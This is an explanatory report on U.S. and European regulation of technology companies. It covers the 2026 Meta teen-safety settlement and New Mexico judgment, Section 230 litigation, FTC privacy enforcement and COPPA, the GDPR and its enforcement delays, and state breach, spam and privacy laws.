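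The possible penalties were very large because consumer and privacy laws allow fines for each violation, and Instagram has millions of young users. *Meta Stares Down Trillion-Dollar Threat as Landmark Social Media Trial Begins* (Mekelburg, 2026) reports that Meta put its maximum exposure at $1.4 trillion and that a lawyer for California suggested about $193 billion.

Meta settled on 26 August. Gonzalez Rogers approved the deal the same day, according to *Judge Approves $17B Settlement In Meta Social Media Addiction MDL* (Mealey's, 2026). The deal covers 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. Texas settled separately for more than $1 billion, and the deal does not cover Florida or New Mexico.

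### What Meta must do

The deal is a consent order, meaning a settlement with public authorities that binds a company for years and carries penalties if broken. For users aged 13 to 17 in the participating states and territories, Meta must:

- limit use of Facebook and Instagram to two hours a day in total, and block both apps between midnight and 6 a.m.
- interrupt users after 15 minutes of continuous use, and again when they reach 60 and 90 minutes in a day
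- silence most notifications overnight and during school hours
- let them turn off autoplay and choose a feed that is not personalised
- hide counts of likes by default and block filters that imitate cosmetic surgery
- answer 90 per cent of their reports of harmful content within six hours.

Within a year, Meta must also be able to distinguish between adults, teenagers and children under 13 to a set standard of accuracy. It must not make misleading statements about its safety features.

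The Minnesota Attorney General calls the time limit a "hard cap", but Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) and the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) both show that a parent can lift it. The limit expires after five years, while most of the other terms last ten. Private messages do not count towards the limit.

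The guaranteed payment is at least $12.2 billion over ten years, or about 6 per cent of the figure California's lawyer had suggested. Meta owes the rest only if its competitors accept similar limits and also make large payments. Meta names YouTube and TikTok as the competitors, while the Minnesota announcement also lists Snapchat. If they agree, the daily limit falls to one hour and the night-time block runs from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m.

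Meta and a committee of up to six attorneys general will jointly choose an independent auditor to check compliance. The auditor can inspect raw data and internal documents, interview staff and take concerns directly to the committee. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Meta must produce a plan to correct any serious weakness the auditor finds, but does not have to follow the auditor's other recommendations. The public will see only summaries of the findings. *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (JURIST, 2026) explains that courts can enforce or modify the terms, but private citizens gain no right to sue over violations.

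The settlement is binding oversight, and it covers details that Congress has never legislated on. It also has gaps that a legislature might have avoided. Jennifer King, a Stanford privacy researcher quoted by Bansal and Hendrix, notes that the terms omit infinite scroll. *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* (Calvert, 2026) reports a complaint that the terms go too far, because some of the changes would violate the First Amendment if a statute required them. A company can agree to things in a settlement that a government could not impose. This makes settlements powerful, but it also lets officials and one large firm write rules that they then press on the firm's competitors.

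Design claims explain only part of the result. Meta admitted no wrongdoing, and the accusations of deception and unlawful data collection would have remained even if Section 230 had blocked every design claim. Gonzalez Rogers had ruled in June that Meta had not met the notice and consent requirements of the federal children's privacy law, if that law applied.

### Who can sue

School districts have had less success than the states or K.G.M. They say they had to spend money on counselling and discipline because of students' compulsive use of social media. Kuhl dismissed the claims of four test districts in June 2024. Her reasons ranged from Section 230 to the economic loss doctrine (Goldman, 2024, *Court Dismisses School Districts' Lawsuits Over Social Media "Addiction"*). That doctrine generally prevents negligence suits over purely financial losses. She also reasoned that the districts themselves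 do not become addicted (Insurance Journal, 2024).

A California appeals court has since agreed that the four districts, in California, Florida, Washington and Rhode Island, cannot sue for negligence or nuisance, according to Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits*.

Schools have fared better in federal court. Gonzalez Rogers allowed a district in Breathitt County, Kentucky, to take the same two kinds of claim to trial in a 2026 order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Meta settled with the district in May, and about 1,200 other districts still had claims, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Sidesteps School Social Media Lawsuit* (2026). Even plaintiffs who get past Section 230 are therefore still subject to ordinary negligence law, which limits who can recover and for what.

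### Are these really claims about content?

Mike Masnick thinks the distinction between design and content "falls apart completely". In Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026), he asks readers to imagine an Instagram on which every post is a video of paint drying. He argues that nobody would become addicted to it, even with the same infinite scroll, autoplay and notifications, so the harm comes from the posts. He also quotes the law professor Eric Goldman, who argues that a social media service consists of other people's content, so decisions about how to present it are editorial. On this view, any website that sorts posts, even by putting the newest first, could face a design claim.

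The paint example does show that autoplay is harmless without interesting videos, but that isn't enough to support Masnick's argument. Many products do harm only in combination with something else. Snapchat's filter, for example, was harmless when the car was parked. Section 230 protection depends on whether a claim treats the company as the publisher of other people's content, not on whether that content was one of the causes of harm. A duty to stop autoplay at midnight doesn't treat the company as a publisher, because the duty is the same whether the next video is about football or self-harm. Most of what Meta agreed to do in August also applies regardless of content, since it can be enforced by tracking time.

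The objection is much stronger against claims about recommendations. To stop promoting hateful posts or choking videos, a company has to know which posts are hateful and which videos show choking. The Ninth Circuit essentially accepted the objection in the Myanmar case. In *Anderson*, the court avoided it only by treating the feed as TikTok's own speech.

Masnick's worry about small sites also deserves weight. A forum run by three volunteers can't afford a trial to prove that its sorting order is reasonable, and since the August ruling it has no automatic right to an early appeal if a judge lets the case proceed. That is a reason to screen out weak claims quickly, but not to protect every feature of every service.

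### What Congress and the appeals courts have left open

Some senators want to remove the protection altogether. Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, introduced the *Sunset Section 230 Act* on 17 December 2025 with nine co-sponsors from both parties. It would repeal Section 230 two years after becoming law. The bill went to the Commerce Committee, which had not considered amendments or voted on it by its March 2026 hearing on Section 230's thirtieth anniversary. Ted Cruz, who chairs the committee, opposes repeal because he expects platforms to censor more to avoid lawsuits, according to Roll Call's *Online liability shield still a lightning rod after 30 years*. The bill will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027 unless both houses pass it first.

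Judges have therefore done most of the narrowing of Section 230, and they disagree. In April 2026 the highest court in Massachusetts held that the law does not automatically protect companies from claims about how they design their products, according to the Massachusetts Attorney General's *AG Campbell Reaches Landmark Settlement With Meta* (2026). Federal appeals courts are split over whether it protects recommendations, so a family in Pennsylvania can bring a claim over TikTok's feed that a family in California probably can't. The Supreme Court has not returned to the question since *Gonzalez*.

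An appeal of the Los Angeles verdict would be the most direct test still to come. Meta and YouTube can ask California's appeals courts to decide whether Kuhl should have let a jury hear claims about autoplay and similar features. If they win, thousands of pending suits would lose much of their value, but Meta would still owe the states at least $12.2 billion and have to follow the August settlement.

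## How did American privacy promises become enforceable?

Several of the recent cases against Meta accused the company of breaking its promises, a claim that Section 230 does little to block. American regulators developed this approach in privacy cases in the late 1990s. Congress passed a privacy law for children in 1998 but never passed a general one, so the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer-protection agency, began to enforce the promises companies had chosen to make about their customers' data. This approach has since led to a $5 billion federal penalty and a $25 billion state judgment, both over Facebook.

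### Three tests of self-regulation

The White House said in its 1997 Framework that it would reconsider self-regulation on privacy if private efforts failed. The FTC tested those efforts against four principles that government agencies in the United States, Canada and Europe had developed since 1973. Notice means telling people what a site collects, and why, before collecting it. Choice means letting them refuse further uses of their data, such as marketing or transfer to other firms. Access means letting them see and correct their records, and security means taking reasonable steps to protect those records.

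In March 1998, 40 Federal Trade Commission staff members spent two weeks searching more than 1,400 websites. In a sample of 674 that represented American commercial sites in general, 92 per cent collected personal information, but only 14 per cent gave any notice of their practices and about 2 per cent had a comprehensive privacy policy. The industry's own guidelines encouraged notice and some choice but left out access, security and enforcement. In June 1998, the commissioners voted 5–0 to release a report on these findings, which concluded that industry's efforts "have fallen short of what is needed to protect consumers". The enactment lag for privacy starts from that conclusion, but the commission asked for a law only on children's data and gave companies more time on everything else.

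Mary Culnan, a professor at Georgetown University, ran the survey behind the second test in 1999. Two-thirds of the busy sites in her random sample posted something about privacy, but only 10 per cent touched on all four principles. In July a majority of the commissioners decided to wait again. Commissioner Sheila Anthony already preferred legislation, while her colleague Orson Swindle thought the commission's report too gloomy. He wrote in *Separate Statement of Commissioner Orson Swindle* (1999) that he had voted for the report "with great reluctance", because it gave more prominence to the bad figures from 1998 than to the good new ones.

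For the third test, in February and March 2000, staff read the privacy statements of 91 of the 100 busiest sites and of 335 randomly chosen sites with at least 39,000 visitors a month each. The 2000 figures for all four principles cover only sites that collected identifying information. The figures in brackets are Swindle's and follow Culnan's more lenient scoring as closely as possible.

| | 1998 | 1999 | 2000 |
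|---|---|---|---|
| Wider sample | 674 commercial sites of all sizes | Random sample of busy sites | 335 busy sites |
| Any privacy statement | 14% | 66% | 88% |
| All four principles | No comparable figure | 10% | 20% (25%) |
| Busiest sites | 111 sites | About 100 sites | 91 sites |
| Any privacy statement | 71% | 93% | 100% |
| All four principles | No comparable figure | 22% | 42% (57%) |

The jump from 14 to 66 per cent overstates the improvement, because the 1998 sample included small sites and the later samples did not. The figures for the busiest sites are a fairer comparison, and most of those sites had already posted something about privacy in 1998.

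The Federal Trade Commission's *Privacy Online* (2000) made "any privacy statement" a very easy test to pass: a page that said only "This is a Secure Order Form" would have counted. To score for notice, a site needed a privacy policy that said anything at all about what data it collected, how it used them and whether it passed them on. Access was harder to judge because the commission's 40-member advisory committee could not agree on what reasonable access meant. Even when staff ignored access and security, only 41 per cent of the random sample and 60 per cent of the busiest sites met the standards for notice and choice.

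The industry enforced privacy promises mainly through privacy seals, badges that a site could display if it accepted a seal company's rules and monitoring. TRUSTe, the first such company, had licensed more than 1,200 sites by 2000. Only 8 per cent of the random sample displayed any seal, compared with 45 per cent of the busiest sites. The value of a seal also depended on how well the company monitored sites. In 2014 the FTC accused TRUSTe of skipping more than 1,000 of the annual reviews it had promised, and TRUSTe paid $200,000 to settle.

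In May 2000 the commissioners voted 3–2 to ask Congress for a law that would require consumer websites to follow all four principles and let an agency write the detailed rules. The majority wanted the statute itself to use general, technology-neutral terms, which would have addressed much of the White House's 1997 objection that internet laws go out of date before they take effect.

### The dissents

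*Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Orson Swindle* called the report "embarrassingly flawed" and argued that its figures showed self-regulation working. The share of the random sample with a full privacy policy had risen from 44 to 62 per cent in a year. The majority had compared its finding that 20 per cent of sites met all four principles with Culnan's 10 per cent, although it had scored sites more strictly than she had. On the closest equivalent scoring, the results for both the random sample and the busiest sites had more than doubled in a year.

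He also listed voluntary schemes that the majority had left out. More than 2,000 companies in the Direct Marketing Association had promised to let customers opt out of data exchanges. Firms including IBM, Microsoft and Disney had committed to withholding advertising money from partners without good privacy policies.

Swindle's most serious complaint was that the majority had proposed a law for every consumer website without estimating what it would cost them. The majority had cited a forecast that privacy fears could cost online shops up to $18 billion in sales by 2002. Swindle checked the full study and found that the forecasters had assumed that industry would do nothing, that the government would pass privacy legislation, and that this legislation would make consumers more worried.

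Swindle was right about the trend and about the missing estimate of costs. But even by his own figure, three-quarters of the random sample fell short of the four principles. His remedy for unhappy customers was to shop elsewhere, which they could do only if sites told them clearly what happened to their data. Just 55 per cent of the random sample met even the lenient test for notice. The busiest sites did much better, probably because they had reputations to protect, so a law would have mattered most for less busy sites.

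Thomas Leary dissented in part, but he agreed in a statement to the Senate that some legislation was appropriate (Federal Trade Commission, 2000). He thought clear notice would be enough in most cases and wanted any law to cover offline businesses too. Four of the five commissioners therefore favoured some kind of privacy law.

Congress passed neither version. In July 2000 a majority of the Federal Trade Commission approved a privacy code from the Network Advertising Initiative, a group of companies that placed ads across many websites. The commission praised the code but said "backstop legislation" was still necessary. The next chairman, Timothy Muris, stopped asking for legislation in 2001 and put more money into enforcing existing law. A Senate committee approved a general privacy bill in 2002, but the full Senate never voted on it. The enactment lag for a general privacy law now exceeds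 28 years.

### Why children got a law

For children's data, the lag was less than five months. Clinton signed the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) in October 1998 as part of a large spending bill. Websites aimed at children under 13 must tell parents what data they collect and get a parent's verifiable consent before collecting it. Parents can also review and delete what a site holds about their child. The same duties apply to any other site that knows it is collecting data from a child under 13.

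In the commission's 1998 survey of 212 children's sites, 89 per cent collected personal information from children, but only 23 per cent told them to ask their parents first and fewer than 10 per cent gave parents any control. Self-regulation also relied on customers reading a privacy notice and deciding for themselves, which young children could not be expected to do. Swindle's argument that customers could shop elsewhere was therefore hard to apply to them.

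Timing and scope probably mattered as much. All five commissioners supported the report that asked for a children's law, when the evidence against self-regulation was strongest. By the time a bare majority asked for a general law two years later, companies could point to real improvement. A children's law also imposed costs on only a small part of the industry, whereas the 2000 proposal would have covered nearly every commercial website.

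Under COPPA, a trade group can write its own guidelines, and if the FTC approves them, companies that follow them have a safe harbour. Congress never extended this form of co-regulation to adults' data.

The costs that worried Swindle were real. The commission's rules took effect in April 2000, and he cited press reports that some small companies had already stopped serving children. One lawyer expected her clients to spend $60,000 to $100,000 a year on compliance. In 1998 the commission had also asked Congress to require sites to tell the parents of older children about data collection and let them have the data removed, but COPPA does not protect anyone aged 13 or over. State attorneys general addressed part of that gap in their 2026 settlement with Meta.

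The FTC can seek fines for a first violation of COPPA, and it began collecting small ones in 2001. It did not collect one above $100 million until Google and YouTube agreed to pay $170 million in September 2019, almost 21 years after Clinton signed the law.

### How a promise becomes a duty

For adults, the FTC relied on the Federal Trade Commission Act, which has banned deceptive business practices since 1938. The method has four steps:

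1. A company publishes a promise about personal data, usually in a privacy policy. No general federal law requires it to publish one.
2. The company does something different. If the promise would matter to customers and was likely to mislead them, breaking it is a deceptive practice, even if the company never meant to deceive anyone.
3. The FTC investigates, and the company usually settles by accepting a consent order. The commission generally cannot fine a company for a first deception of this kind. It can, however, write new duties into the order, such as outside audits, and these often last 20 years.
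4. If the company breaks the order, the government can ask a court for a penalty for each violation.

The FTC brought its first internet privacy case in August 1998, against GeoCities, which hosted people's personal web pages. It alleged that GeoCities had passed members' details to marketers after promising not to without permission. GeoCities denied this but accepted an order and paid no fine. Google accepted an order in 2011 over its social network, Buzz. In 2012 it paid $22.5 million because the FTC said it had broken that order by misleading users of Apple's Safari browser about tracking.

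The FTC can use a consent order to hold a company to more than its original promise, including some of the duties that Congress declined to impose on all companies. But it can do so only after that company has misled people, and the order doesn't impose those duties on competitors.

### Facebook's two federal orders

Facebook, now Meta, accepted a 20-year order that the FTC made final in August 2012. The commission had accused it of making public some information that users had set as private. Facebook had also let people restrict their posts to friends without making clear that their friends' apps could still collect the data. Facebook paid no money under the order, but it had to stop misrepresenting its privacy settings, get users' consent before overriding them, run a privacy programme and submit to an outside assessment every two years.

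Cambridge Analytica, a British political consulting firm, obtained data in much the same way. A few hundred thousand people installed a personality quiz on Facebook that also collected information about their friends. Its developer gathered data from roughly 87 million profiles and sold it to the firm, whose clients included Donald Trump's 2016 presidential campaign. Facebook learned of the sale from a press report in December 2015 but did not tell the affected users until after newspapers exposed the full story in March 2018. Between those dates, the accounting firm PwC, which carried out the assessments under the 2012 order, reported that Facebook's privacy controls were working effectively.

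The FTC concluded that Facebook had broken the order, partly by again misleading people about what data their friends' apps could collect. In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, then by far the largest privacy penalty anywhere. It also accepted a stricter order that requires Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, to certify compliance personally. The FTC approved the settlement 3–2. The dissenters objected that it placed no real limits on data collection and did not hold Zuckerberg responsible for the violations.

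Almost seven years passed between the first order and the penalty. The order allowed the FTC to impose a very large penalty, but did not prevent the kind of data sharing that had led to the order.

### New Mexico's $25 billion judgment

New Mexico sued Facebook in 2021 under the state's Unfair Practices Act, a consumer-protection law more than 50 years old. States can use such laws to seek fines without first obtaining an order. New Mexico could seek up to $5,000 for each wilful violation.

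After a two-week trial, jurors in Santa Fe decided on 25 September 2026 that 26 of 29 statements by Meta and its leaders were misleading (Knauth and Novak Jones, 2026, *Meta has strong chance of getting $25 billion New Mexico penalty slashed*). One exhibit was a 2010 newspaper article in which Zuckerberg told users, "You have control over how your information is shared."

The statements covered users' control of their data, misinformation, hate speech, equal enforcement of Facebook's rules, and its response to Cambridge Analytica. *Potential $219 billion penalty* (Hendricks, 2026) reports that jurors also found that Facebook had taken grossly unfair advantage of people's lack of knowledge in all five areas. They rejected claims that it had lied about removing harmful content, including COVID-19 misinformation, according to *New Mexico jury finds Facebook liable for deceiving users about privacy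 protections* (Schuettler, 2026). The three statements that jurors did not find misleading were probably about removing such content.

For each misleading statement in the case, jurors counted one violation for every person in New Mexico who might have seen it. For some statements, that was the state's whole population of 2.1 million. The total was 43,899,720 violations, an average of about 1.7 million per statement. At $5,000 each, the maximum penalty was about $219.5 billion.

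On 21 October, Judge Francis Mathew held that the law would justify the maximum penalty but reduced it to $25 billion, or about $570 per violation. The state had asked for $35 billion to $40 billion, and Meta had argued for no more than $3.45 billion. Hendricks (2026), in *'No corporation is too powerful'*, reports Mathew's finding that Facebook kept making promises after its employees had warned that it could not keep them. After the Cambridge Analytica scandal, for example, it promised to tell users when apps misused their data, but it notified them about two apps out of thousands.

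Meta says it will win on appeal. Its chief legal officer, C.J. Mahoney, called the case an attempt to "impose a tax on speech" (Schuettler, 2026, *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users*). The company argues that New Mexico never showed that any resident saw the statements, relied on them or suffered harm, and that such a large penalty would violate constitutional limits on fines.

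Meta's best argument is about how the violations were counted. Peter Ormerod, a law professor at Villanova University, told Knauth and Novak Jones that the judgment was most vulnerable for counting violations without proof that anyone saw the statements. Eric Goldman, who also criticises design claims, asked, "How many times can a single person be duped by the same entity?" Daryl Lim of Penn State Dickinson Law thought the penalty would not be overturned for its size alone, because the legislature had authorised a fine for each wilful violation.

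The final figure could therefore be far lower. Even Meta's own ceiling of $3.45 billion would be more than two-thirds of the 2019 federal penalty, though the state has less than 1 per cent of the country's population. Interest runs at 15 per cent a year, or about $10.3 million a day, so an appeal lasting three or four years could add $11 billion to $15 billion if Meta lost outright. Mathew has yet to decide whether to order changes at the company, including the independent monitor the state wants.

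### Is it safer to promise less?

The Federal Trade Commission acknowledged in its 2000 report that it generally could not require companies to adopt privacy policies or follow the four principles. A careful company that published detailed commitments could therefore face more legal risk than a careless one that published none. Congress had quickly fixed a similar problem that Ain's ruling created for services that moderated posts, but it did not fix this one.

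Companies kept making privacy promises even as the FTC began to enforce them. The share of the busiest sites with some privacy statement rose from 71 to 100 per cent in the two years when the FTC brought its first cases. Advertisers and customers wanted to see a policy, and since 2004 California has required one from commercial sites that collect its residents' data.

Because the FTC can hold companies to their privacy promises, companies have an incentive to word them vaguely. A company that writes "we may share your information with our partners" has made a statement it can hardly break. The FTC can also act against unfair practices, which do not depend on a promise, but it must then show that the practice caused or was likely to cause substantial injury, that people could not reasonably avoid the injury, and that the benefits did not outweigh it. This is much harder than comparing a company's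 conduct with its own policy.

The New Mexico judgment gives companies more reason to be cautious about what they say. It amounts to about $960 million for each misleading statement, and many of the statements were public remarks by Zuckerberg and Sheryl Sandberg, then the company's chief operating officer. Lawyers at other companies will probably tell executives to offer fewer reassurances, and the same advice would apply to an AI developer describing its safety measures. Mahoney's complaint about a tax on speech has some force, although a company can avoid liability by saying only what is true.

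Promising less is not always bad for the public. If Facebook had said plainly in 2010 that apps could collect people's data through their friends, users and journalists could have objected years before Cambridge Analytica collected data that way. A vague policy is worse because it neither protects people nor warns them. Deception law can do little about vagueness, but a statute can set a minimum that applies whatever a company promises, as COPPA does for children under 13.

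## What happened when one jurisdiction legislated first?

Congress never set a minimum standard for adults' data, but other legislatures did, and their laws affected many American companies. The European Union adopted a general privacy law in 1995, and California passed one in 2018. Since 2003 California has also made companies tell people when someone steals their data, a rule that every other state has copied. But Congress overrode California's strict spam law before it took effect.

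### How a law reaches companies elsewhere

A government can set conditions on doing business with its residents, even for companies based abroad. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Europe's current privacy law, covers any company that offers goods or services to people in the European Union or tracks their behaviour there. A company that ignores it risks fines and orders against its European subsidiary. American states have similar power over what people sell to their residents. In 2023 the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from farms that confine breeding pigs too tightly, although nearly all the farms affected are in other states.

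Companies follow a foreign law for customers in that country. They extend it to everyone else only if running two versions of a product costs more than running one, or if customers elsewhere want the same treatment. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named the spread of European rules in this way the "Brussels effect".

Companies do not automatically extend one jurisdiction's rules to users elsewhere. When the GDPR took effect in May 2018, Microsoft offered the law's main rights to customers worldwide. Facebook instead moved about 1.5 billion users in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America out of their contracts with its Irish subsidiary. Those contracts would have brought them under the new law. The *Los Angeles Times* blocked European readers. Social media companies already know roughly where their users live, so they can easily treat them differently by location.

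A government can also stop data from leaving the country. In 1989 Fiat wanted to send employee records from France to Italy, which had no privacy law. The French regulator allowed it only after the Italian parent company promised by contract to follow French rules. Disputes like this gave European companies and governments a reason to want a common standard.

### The American exception

The European Union's Data Protection Directive of October 1995 required every member state to adopt the same basic protections, so that data could move freely between them. In general, companies could send personal data outside the Union only to countries with an "adequate level of protection", a standard the United States was unlikely to meet.

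European negotiators wanted Congress to pass a general privacy law. The Clinton administration insisted on industry self-regulation instead, according to *Daley and Pitofsky Clash over Internet Privacy* (2000), a State Department bulletin. In July 2000, the European Commission accepted a compromise called Safe Harbor. An American company could receive data from Europe if it declared to the Commerce Department each year that it followed seven principles, on matters such as notice, choice and security. The FTC could enforce the declaration like any other privacy promise.

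Commerce Secretary William Daley admitted in the same bulletin that some companies were avoiding the FTC by making no promises. Safe Harbor reduced that problem by requiring a promise from companies that needed European data. But the promise covered only data from Europe, and the FTC did not bring its first Safe Harbor case until 2009.

Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance led to the collapse of Safe Harbor. In June 2013 Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, asked the Irish regulator to stop Facebook from sending his data to the United States. The regulator refused to investigate because the Commission had approved the deal. On 6 October 2015 the EU's highest court annulled that approval, on which more than 4,000 companies relied. The judges objected to two things that no company could fix by promising to behave better: American agencies could have general access to the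 content of people's communications, and Europeans had no way to challenge this in court.

The same court annulled a replacement deal in July 2020. To get a third one, which the Commission approved in July 2023, President Biden restricted surveillance by executive order and created a body to hear Europeans' complaints. European law changed American government practice because companies on both sides of the Atlantic needed to transfer data, but it did not produce a general American privacy law. Each deal let companies receive European data without such a law, which gave them less reason to ask Congress for one.

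### Large fines, slowly

The 1995 directive left enforcement to national laws, some of them very weak. When Britain's regulator fined Facebook over Cambridge Analytica in 2018, the old law still applied and capped the fine at £500,000. The Commission had proposed a replacement in January 2012. Legislators adopted the GDPR in April 2016, after almost 4,000 amendments in the European Parliament, and gave companies until 25 May 2018 to comply. The regulation applies directly in every member state and allows fines of up to €20 million or 4 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

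The first fine above €100 million came in July 2021, when Luxembourg fined Amazon €746 million. This was five years and three months after the GDPR was adopted, including a two-year grace period. By January 2026 European regulators had imposed €7.1 billion in fines, of which Ireland imposed €4.04 billion, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *GDPR fines and data breach survey* (2026). Nine of the ten largest fines were against big technology companies. The table lists the three largest fines in the survey and a more recent one against Google.

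| Company | Regulator | Start of case | Fine | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Ireland | Inquiry, August 2020 | €1.2 billion, May 2023 | 2 years 9 months |
| Amazon | Luxembourg | Complaint, May 2018 | €746 million, July 2021 | 3 years 2 months |
| TikTok | Ireland | Inquiry, September 2021 | €530 million, April 2025 | 3 years 7 months |
| Google | Ireland | Inquiry, February 2020 | €403 million, September 2026 | 6 years 7 months |

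Even these figures make the system look more effective than it was. Meta's fine was for sending Europeans' data to the United States, which Schrems had first complained about in 2013. Meta was also ordered to suspend the transfers within five months, but the European Commission approved the third transatlantic deal before the deadline. The Google decision, announced by Ireland's Data Protection Commission (2026), covers how three location features worked between May 2018 and February 2020. The regulator gave Google six months to comply, but Google had already made several changes, according to The Irish Times' *Google fine of more than €400m a win for data protection watchdogs* (2026).

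Ireland has imposed about €4.5 billion in fines but has so far collected barely €20 million, less than half of 1 per cent, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026). An Irish court must confirm a fine before the company has to pay it, and an appeal can delay payment for years.

### Why so much depended on Ireland

European legislators wanted a company to deal with one regulator rather than 27. In a cross-border case, the procedure runs as follows:

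1. The regulator in the country where the company has its European headquarters takes the lead. For Google, Meta and TikTok, that is Ireland.
2. It investigates and sends a draft decision to the other national regulators concerned, who have four weeks to object.
3. If they can't agree, the European Data Protection Board, on which all the national regulators sit, settles the dispute by a binding vote.
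4. The lead regulator issues the final decision, which the company can challenge in court.

Outside urgent cases, other regulators can do little until Ireland produces a draft, so a small country's regulator became a bottleneck for much of the industry. In 2025 it finished four large inquiries and imposed just over €530 million in fines, according to Telecompaper's *DPC publishes annual report; new research into 'sharenting'*. TikTok's fine accounts for almost all of that sum, so the other three inquiries together produced less than €1 million.

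Critics also accuse Ireland of going easy on companies that employ many people there. Its draft fines give the accusation some support. Ireland proposed no fine at all in the Meta transfer case, and the other regulators voted to require one. For WhatsApp in 2021, it proposed at most €50 million, then imposed €225 million after the other regulators objected. But Ireland has issued eight of the ten largest fines, and it has to follow national procedures that let companies respond at each stage and contest mistakes in court.

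The one-regulator rule doesn't cover the separate European law on cookies, the small files that websites use to recognise visitors, so France's regulator could act against Google directly. It checked Google's French site in March 2020 and fined the company €100 million that December. The cases aren't equivalent, because a cookie placed without consent is easier to prove than unfair processing of location data. Still, the difference between nine months and six and a half years suggests that the division of labour between regulators caused a good part of the delay.

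In November 2025, nine years after adopting the GDPR, the EU adopted deadlines for cross-border cases under it. The deadlines, normally 12 to 15 months for an investigation, will apply from 2027.

### Europe considers loosening the law

On 19 November 2025, two days after the EU adopted those deadlines, the Commission proposed weaker duties in the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to several technology laws. It would narrow the definition of personal data, so that information would not always count as personal just because somebody could use it to identify an individual. Companies would have to report only data breaches that pose a high risk to people, and would have 96 hours to do so instead of 72. The proposal would also make it easier to train AI on personal data.

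The EU's data protection authorities conditionally supported the changes in February 2026 but had serious reservations about some of them, according to Lexgo's *The Digital Omnibus GDPR update*. Member states announced their position on 21 October, in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). They would keep the existing definition of personal data, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. But they would let companies use sensitive data for AI training and biometric checks under new safeguards, and would drop the consent requirement for some cookies.

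Neither side of the debate likes where the reform is heading. *EU Member States approve “digital expropriation” of Europeans for AI companies*, from Schrems's campaign group noyb, objects to "massive loopholes for AI". *Digital Omnibus AI is nearing the finish line*, from the law firm Noerr, says the Commission was right in principle to propose changing the definition of personal data, and treats the retreat from that change as evidence of how weak the reform is.

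None of this is law yet. When member states announced their position, the European Parliament had not yet agreed on its own, and noyb's *Who in the EU Parliament fights for your privacy* counts more than 1,000 proposed amendments on privacy alone. The three institutions can begin final negotiations only after Parliament decides. The GDPR took more than four years to pass, so undoing it may also take a long time.

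### California's breach letters

In 2002 hackers broke into a database with payroll details of about 265,000 California state employees, including legislators. That September the state passed a law requiring any business with computerised data on Californians to tell them if an unauthorised person obtained certain unencrypted details, such as Social Security numbers. The law took effect on 1 July 2003.

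Few people outside California noticed its breach notification law until February 2005, when the data broker ChoicePoint admitted that it had sold personal records to identity thieves. ChoicePoint first wrote to about 35,000 Californians, as the law required. Attorneys general elsewhere then asked about their own residents, and the company notified more than 100,000 people in other states. It could not publicly defend notifying only Californians, even though it could easily separate them from everyone else on a mailing list.

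About 20 states passed similar laws that year. The last states to pass one were Alabama and South Dakota, in March 2018. Congress debated many bills on breach notices but did not pass a general one, although it adopted a rule for health records in 2009. A company that loses data on customers across the country now has to follow dozens of overlapping laws, which differ on what counts as a breach and how quickly the company must notify customers. The main duty is the same in all of them, so a company can meet many of the requirements by following the strictest law.

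### Congress erases a spam law

By 2003 more than 30 states had laws on spam. Most of them targeted deception or let people opt out of further messages. On 23 September 2003 California went much further and banned unsolicited commercial email to or from the state unless the recipient had consented or was already a customer. Recipients could sue for $1,000 per message, up to $1 million per incident. The law was due to take effect on 1 January 2004.

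Twelve weeks later, George W. Bush signed the CAN-SPAM Act, which took effect on the same New Year's Day. Ron Wyden, who had co-written Section 230, was one of its two main Senate sponsors. The Act lets a company email anyone until that person objects. Commercial messages must have a working way to unsubscribe, a postal address, and honest sender details and subject lines. Federal agencies, state attorneys general and internet providers can enforce the Act, but recipients can't sue.

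The Act overrode state laws that expressly regulated commercial email, except where they banned falsity or deception. It overrode California's consent rule before anybody could use it. The exception still matters to marketers. In 2025 Washington State's highest court held that the state's law covers any false or misleading information in a subject line, including false claims about when a sale ends.

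Congress had a good argument for a single national rule. An email address doesn't show where its owner lives, so a company could not easily follow a different law for each state. But Congress could have made California's standard the national one. The EU had adopted a consent rule for marketing email to individuals in 2002.

Spam kept growing for years after the Act. A stricter law would probably not have stopped most of it, because criminals sent it from other people's infected computers, and Europeans received plenty of it too. The override mattered more for ordinary companies, which would have needed permission to email Californians but could now email first and wait for a complaint.

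### A privacy act that Congress could not replace

California's 2018 privacy act also began with a threat. Alastair Mactaggart, a property developer, had gathered enough signatures to put a strict privacy measure on the ballot. Legislators wrote and passed a bill in about a week so that he would withdraw the measure, and the governor signed it on 28 June, five weeks after the GDPR took effect. From January 2020, Californians could see the data that larger companies held on them, have it deleted and stop its sale. Voters strengthened the law in November 2020 and created an agency to enforce it.

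By June 2026, 22 states had general privacy laws, according to Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026). Kerry (2026) explains in *Springtime in Washington means it's time for another round* that 19 states, starting with Virginia in 2021, used a template from a failed Washington State bill rather than copying California. Most of these states let a company collect any data relevant to the purposes stated in its own privacy policy. That preserves much of the notice-and-choice system that the FTC found inadequate in 2000, although the states also give people rights to see, delete and correct their data. Maryland and Connecticut set tighter limits on what companies may collect.

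Congress has made three serious attempts at a national privacy law since 2022. The first was a bill, backed by both parties, that would have allowed limited private lawsuits and overridden state laws, with a list of exceptions. A House committee approved it 53–2 in July 2022. Speaker Nancy Pelosi of California declined to hold a vote of the full House because her state's leaders objected to losing parts of their own law.

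The second bill collapsed in June 2024, before the full committee could vote. Its Republican sponsor dropped a section on discrimination to satisfy her own party, and lost the support of Democrats and civil-rights groups. Ted Cruz, who has also proposed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, opposed letting individuals sue under the bill. Preemption was only part of the reason it failed.

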